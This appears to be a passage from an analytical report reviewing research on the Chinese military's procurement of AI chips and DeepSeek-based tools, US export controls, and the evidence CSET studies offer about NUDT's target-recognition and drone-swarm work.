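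In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling with language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen H100s fill about two standard servers, which is enough to run those models but far from enough to train a leading one. An order that small is also hard to stop at a border. In July 2024, another unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

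DeepSeek releases models that others can download and adapt. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. Another request that August was for a DeepSeek system that could translate, analyze flight paths and compare images.

The PLA can get such systems without hiring DeepSeek. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. The company was founded only in 2023, but an older contractor can build a product around DeepSeek's model.

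Researchers outside CSET have found contractors doing this. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement documents, all from a six-month period, that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts to build them. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a privately owned company in Shanxi province that may work on classified projects and relies mainly on Huawei processors.

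This evidence comes from different contracts and supports CSET's finding that private firms matter. It is only partly independent, though, because both groups rely on what the PLA chooses to publish. Cheung also told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm that shift or verify all of Jamestown's tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

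A claim to use only Chinese hardware may not be reliable. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study for the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found that American chips were frequently disguised inside "domestic" servers. Costello traced a network of 374 companies and concluded that export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not cut off the supply. PLA bodies requested specific chip models 540 times from 2019 to 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

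Some Chinese military researchers doubt that DeepSeek's models are ready for combat. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army artillery academy who consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. V3 suits these vehicles better, but it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

### The argument over export controls

McFaul and Bresnick argue that tighter controls would slow the PLA by reducing the supply of American chips to military buyers and to the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA adopts. The argument about civilian laboratories is stronger, because the PLA's published requests for chips are often small enough for smugglers to fill, while training a leading model takes far more hardware. But limiting the laboratories' supply means restricting sales to civilian customers, and it would not stop the PLA from using models that are already available to download.

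Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Nvidia also told Reuters, in a reply carried by The Jerusalem Post, that military use of restricted products was "a nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. The requests for H100s show that at least some units want them, but McFaul and Bresnick cannot say how many the PLA uses, and many of the documents they read require Chinese technology.

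CSET's researchers concede that restrictions on China could have drawbacks. Fedasiuk and colleagues report a warning from American experts that cutting the Chinese military off from foreign chips could spur China's own chipmaking. McFaul and colleagues say that blanket limits on work with Chinese universities could end productive research and weaken American science, and that controls imposed without allies could hurt American companies. After a congressional committee criticized such ties in 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. McFaul and Bresnick accept that chip restrictions may be costly for industry but consider the risk to national security far graver, though they do not estimate either.

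In December 2025 the Trump administration created a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. By April 2026 members of Congress had proposed dozens of bills to tighten controls, but Congress had not passed them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises the question of whether the government can legally take a share of the proceeds from licensed sales, since the Constitution forbids export taxes and federal law forbids charging for export licenses.

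Restricted buyers still obtain the chips. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported from procurement records that a university with close PLA ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the Entity List. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as two of the routes by which restricted chips reach China. CSET responded to the smuggling problem in September with *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of technology that would let regulators check a chip's location.

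In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that China's military was still seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese processors lag behind (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). The commission also judged that export controls are keeping the PLA behind (Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026). This is compatible with Costello's evidence, because the controls can leave the PLA short of chips even while individual orders get through.

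## What do the studies reveal about NUDT and its intelligence-science units?

CSET's reports contain little about NUDT, and some of it is wrong. Nearly all of it is in *Harnessed Lightning*, which does not mention the College of Intelligence Science and Technology and credits an NUDT survey of drone swarms to another university. The report relies on a single press article for its most serious claim about NUDT, that one of the university's laboratories appears to be driving the development of autonomous weapons.

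The table lists what Fedasiuk and colleagues write about NUDT and the evidence they cite.

| Claim about NUDT | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| It awards equipment contracts | CSET's procurement records for 2020 |
| It supports a company that supplies the PLA | A 2018 list from a provincial software association |
| One of its departments gave rise to the PLA's interest in war-gaming | A 2015 magazine article |
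| It published a textbook on electronic warfare | A 2011 book, with a copy on an NUDT website |
| One of its professors writes about AI in public opinion warfare | A *PLA Daily* article from March 2021 |
| Its target recognition laboratory appears to be driving work on autonomous weapons | A news article from August 2020 |

### NUDT in the contract data

Fedasiuk and colleagues do not report how many contracts NUDT awarded in 2020, or whether any were for AI. NUDT is not among the twelve organizations in their table of leading AI buyers, the smallest of which awarded three AI contracts each. It therefore awarded at most two AI contracts, unless the table omits other buyers tied at three. The twelve account for 326 of the 343 AI contracts, which leaves 17 for all other buyers.

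Other military academies bought far more AI than NUDT. The Academy of Military Sciences awarded 34 AI contracts and Naval Aviation University awarded 15. The Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University bought systems for analyzing network traffic and sorting online opinion. Since PLA academies buy AI through public notices, it is surprising that NUDT barely appears in them.

CSET's keyword search may be part of the explanation, because a robotics laboratory might order motors, laser scanners or graphics processors without using an AI-related word in the contract title. Secrecy may be another reason, since the 343 contracts come only from public notices. Of those contracts, 111 do not name an end user, so NUDT could also have received equipment that another body bought.

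The PLA may also assign research to NUDT directly, without a tender. This is a plausible inference, since NUDT belongs to the military, but Fedasiuk and colleagues describe how the PLA buys from suppliers, not how it commissions work from its own universities.

NUDT is also missing from the table of top suppliers, which again lists only those with at least three contracts. About 24 of the suppliers were universities, and only six of them appear in the table. NUDT could be among the other 18 or so, with one or two contracts.

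The raw award data that CSET released should settle the question for 2020. A thorough search would cover NUDT as buyer, end user and supplier, as well as the 63rd Research Institute, which joined NUDT in 2017 but may still buy under its own name. CSET's later reports are less useful here because the 2025 study does not name NUDT as a supplier and readers cannot trace any of the requests in the 2026 study to NUDT.

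One contract shows how NUDT can contribute without appearing as a buyer or seller. In August 2020 the Academy of Military Sciences hired Hunan Gaozhi Technology to supply software for simulating "intelligent" satellites. A provincial list describes the company as a military-civilian enterprise that NUDT and Hunan's science department jointly support, and in 2018 the company received about $110,000 from the province's military-civil fusion fund. Fedasiuk and colleagues mention this only in an endnote and do not say whether NUDT provided money, technology or staff, so the evidence connects NUDT to the company but does not establish that it had a role in the software.

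### American restrictions on NUDT

NUDT is on the Entity List, and it also falls under broader rules because it is part of the PLA. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989. By 2021 it also refused licenses by default for goods relevant to national security if the buyer was a known Chinese military end user, as Fedasiuk and colleagues explain.

In principle, NUDT could still get foreign components through an unlisted reseller, but CSET gives no example of it doing so.

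### War-gaming, jamming and public opinion

According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, the PLA's preoccupation with war-gaming grew out of NUDT's Information Operations and Command Training Department, which created computer-based campaign exercises throughout the 2000s. But in their source, War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, the analyst Dean Cheng credits the exercises to a team at the National Defense University, a separate PLA institution. The similar names probably caused the error.

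The team is connected to NUDT through its leader, Hu Xiaofeng, who studied there and apparently worked there until 1997. The Central Military Commission then reportedly transferred him to the National Defense University to run computer war-gaming. At the time, the PLA had several overlapping programs at staff colleges and regional headquarters, and many officers did not trust them. In 1999, the PLA brought the work together and made the National Defense University its center.

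Hu's team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Its first product, a series of command-training models called "Whetstone", appeared in the early 2000s. A later series, "Absolute Victory", added economic and political factors. Cheng attributes the PLA's renewed interest in studying future wars to the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, not to any one department. Cheng does not describe these games as AI. The AI war game that Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss, AlphaWar, comes from a company called DataExa.

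Similarly, Fedasiuk and colleagues write that NUDT published the textbook, but their endnote names a Beijing publisher, Electronics Industry Publishing House, and cites NUDT only for an online copy. In the book, Yang Xiaoniu argues that American forces depend heavily on battlefield networks and that cutting their communications could paralyze those forces. NUDT's copy suggests that someone there found the book useful for teaching or research, but it does not show that the university shares Yang's view. A 2011 book on jamming communications is also weak evidence of the university's current AI work.

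An NUDT professor wrote the article on public opinion warfare for *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. The professor argues that machines can collect and analyze information about audiences and opponents, and that public opinion warfare now happens in real time. This is one academic's view of what AI makes possible. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe a related purchase by the Information Engineering University, which ordered a system for grouping online opinion. They also report that a company selling opinion-monitoring software claims Dalian Naval Academy as a customer, but they connect no such purchase to NUDT.

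### The target recognition laboratory

Automatic target recognition uses data from a camera, radar or other sensor to identify the kind of object present. A basic system compares the object's signature with a stored library. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that most modern systems relied on preprogrammed rules, an approach dating from the 1970s, rather than machine learning. Alex Barker explains in the Jamestown Foundation's *Giving Precision Munitions Eyes and a Brain* (July 2021) that the newer method is to train a neural network on sample images that include the target. Barker describes this kind of computer vision as one of the PLA's most active areas of AI research.

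Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that NUDT's State Key Laboratory for intelligence science and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shenyang Institute of Automation "appear to be key institutions driving LAWS development in China". LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Fedasiuk and colleagues base their account of the NUDT laboratory on an August 2020 article in The Paper, a state-run news outlet, which described the laboratory's "lifelong pursuit" as giving missiles a "super-powerful brain" for precision strikes. They cite no contract, weapons test or development program involving the laboratory, and they acknowledge that public information about its research is limited. They identify Harbin Engineering University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology as the universities that won target recognition contracts in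 2020.

The article is reasonable evidence that the laboratory wants to make guided missiles more accurate, but much weaker evidence that it is developing autonomous weapons. If an officer orders a missile strike on a particular warship, recognition software could help the missile distinguish it from a nearby freighter, but a person has still chosen the target and decided to attack. An autonomous weapon would select and attack a target without those human decisions. The same software could be useful in both kinds of weapon, so research on recognition does not show how much control the PLA intends to leave to people.

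Fedasiuk and colleagues agree that target recognition alone does not make a weapon autonomous. They also word their executive summary more cautiously than the passage about NUDT, writing only that military-affiliated laboratories are pursuing research on target recognition and fire control that "may be used in LAWS". The evidence supports that wording but not the stronger claim about which institutions are driving the work.

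The studies contain somewhat more evidence about the Shenyang institute. It held a forum on target recognition in 2017 and lists a system for tracking targets from a drone among its achievements. In 2020 it won contracts for a collision-avoidance system and for "intelligent self-flying machinery". This evidence shows that the institute builds uncrewed systems as well as studying recognition, but not that it has built a machine that decides whom to attack.

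The wider context gives some reason for concern. China has publicly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban could exclude many weapons with considerable autonomy. Fedasiuk and colleagues also report that the share of PLA-sponsored research papers on military target recognition rises each year.

PLA writers disagree about fully autonomous weapons. In response to reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked a person in Libya without instructions, three PLA researchers warned in 2021 that such weapons lack moral responsibility and seriously challenge international humanitarian law. Other PLA writers expect combat to become too fast for people to respond without full automation. The dispute concerns the PLA as a whole, and neither view is evidence of what the NUDT laboratory is building.

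*Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) lists the National Key Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition under NUDT's College of Electronic Science and Technology, so the laboratory's work should not count as the work of the College of Intelligence Science and Technology. ("National" and "State" are alternative translations of the same Chinese word.) The paper, published in a Chinese radar journal, reviews methods for judging how well recognition systems perform. This matters to any military buyer because a system that scores well on familiar images may fail in new terrain or weather, or against a disguised target.

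### Drone swarms and the intelligence college

Fedasiuk and colleagues name Beihang, Zhejiang University and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics among the universities that study drone swarms. They do not name NUDT, although one of the main papers they cite appears to come from there. In an endnote, they attribute that paper to Beihang researchers and call it an "extraordinarily detailed report" on American swarms and how the Chinese military could defeat them.

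*Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (2020) is by Wang, Liu and colleagues, and its corresponding author, Wang Xiangke, has an NUDT e-mail address. The journal's website is on Beihang's domain, which probably explains the mistake.

The endnote also gives a misleading impression of the subject. According to its abstract, the paper is mainly a review of how to build and operate swarms of small fixed-wing drones. These aircraft are harder to coordinate than quadcopters because they cannot stop and hover, so every drone has to keep moving while it avoids the others. Wang and colleagues review work on seven topics:

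- system architecture
- communications between the drones
- decision-making and planning
- the aircraft themselves
- flying as a swarm
- safety
- command and control of the swarm

The paper does cite American military projects, including LOCUST, a US Navy swarm program, and Gremlins, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It also cites an American study of how to protect destroyers from drone swarms, and light shows that Intel and the Chinese company EHang have staged with large numbers of drones. Such a review would help a military engineer counter a swarm, but it would be at least as useful to someone trying to build one.

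Wang's earlier papers, which the review cites, are more specific. One from 2019 covers methods and experiments for coordinating the flight of small fixed-wing swarms. Two from 2018 cover keeping a drone on a curved path in wind and holding a formation with a method inspired by a liquid sphere. This is research on control, the calculations that turn a desired path or formation into steering commands. It does not have to involve machine learning, so "AI" describes it only loosely.

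The journal's record does not list Wang's college within NUDT. The paper's subject is close to that of the intelligence college's July 2025 paper on formations with faulty members and unstable links, but that does not prove that the two papers come from the same college. A drone swarm would have to cope with lost members and unstable links if an enemy shot down some of its drones and jammed the rest. But these are also standard problems in control theory, and research on them has uses in satellites and civilian robots.

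The PLA Ground Force's most expensive public AI contract in 2020, worth $890,000, was for a drone swarm and went to a subsidiary of CASC. That company holds a patent on how a swarm of small fixed-wing drones can handle emergencies on its own, which overlaps with the NUDT group's research. Fedasiuk and colleagues give no evidence that the company used NUDT's methods or that any PLA unit has adopted them.
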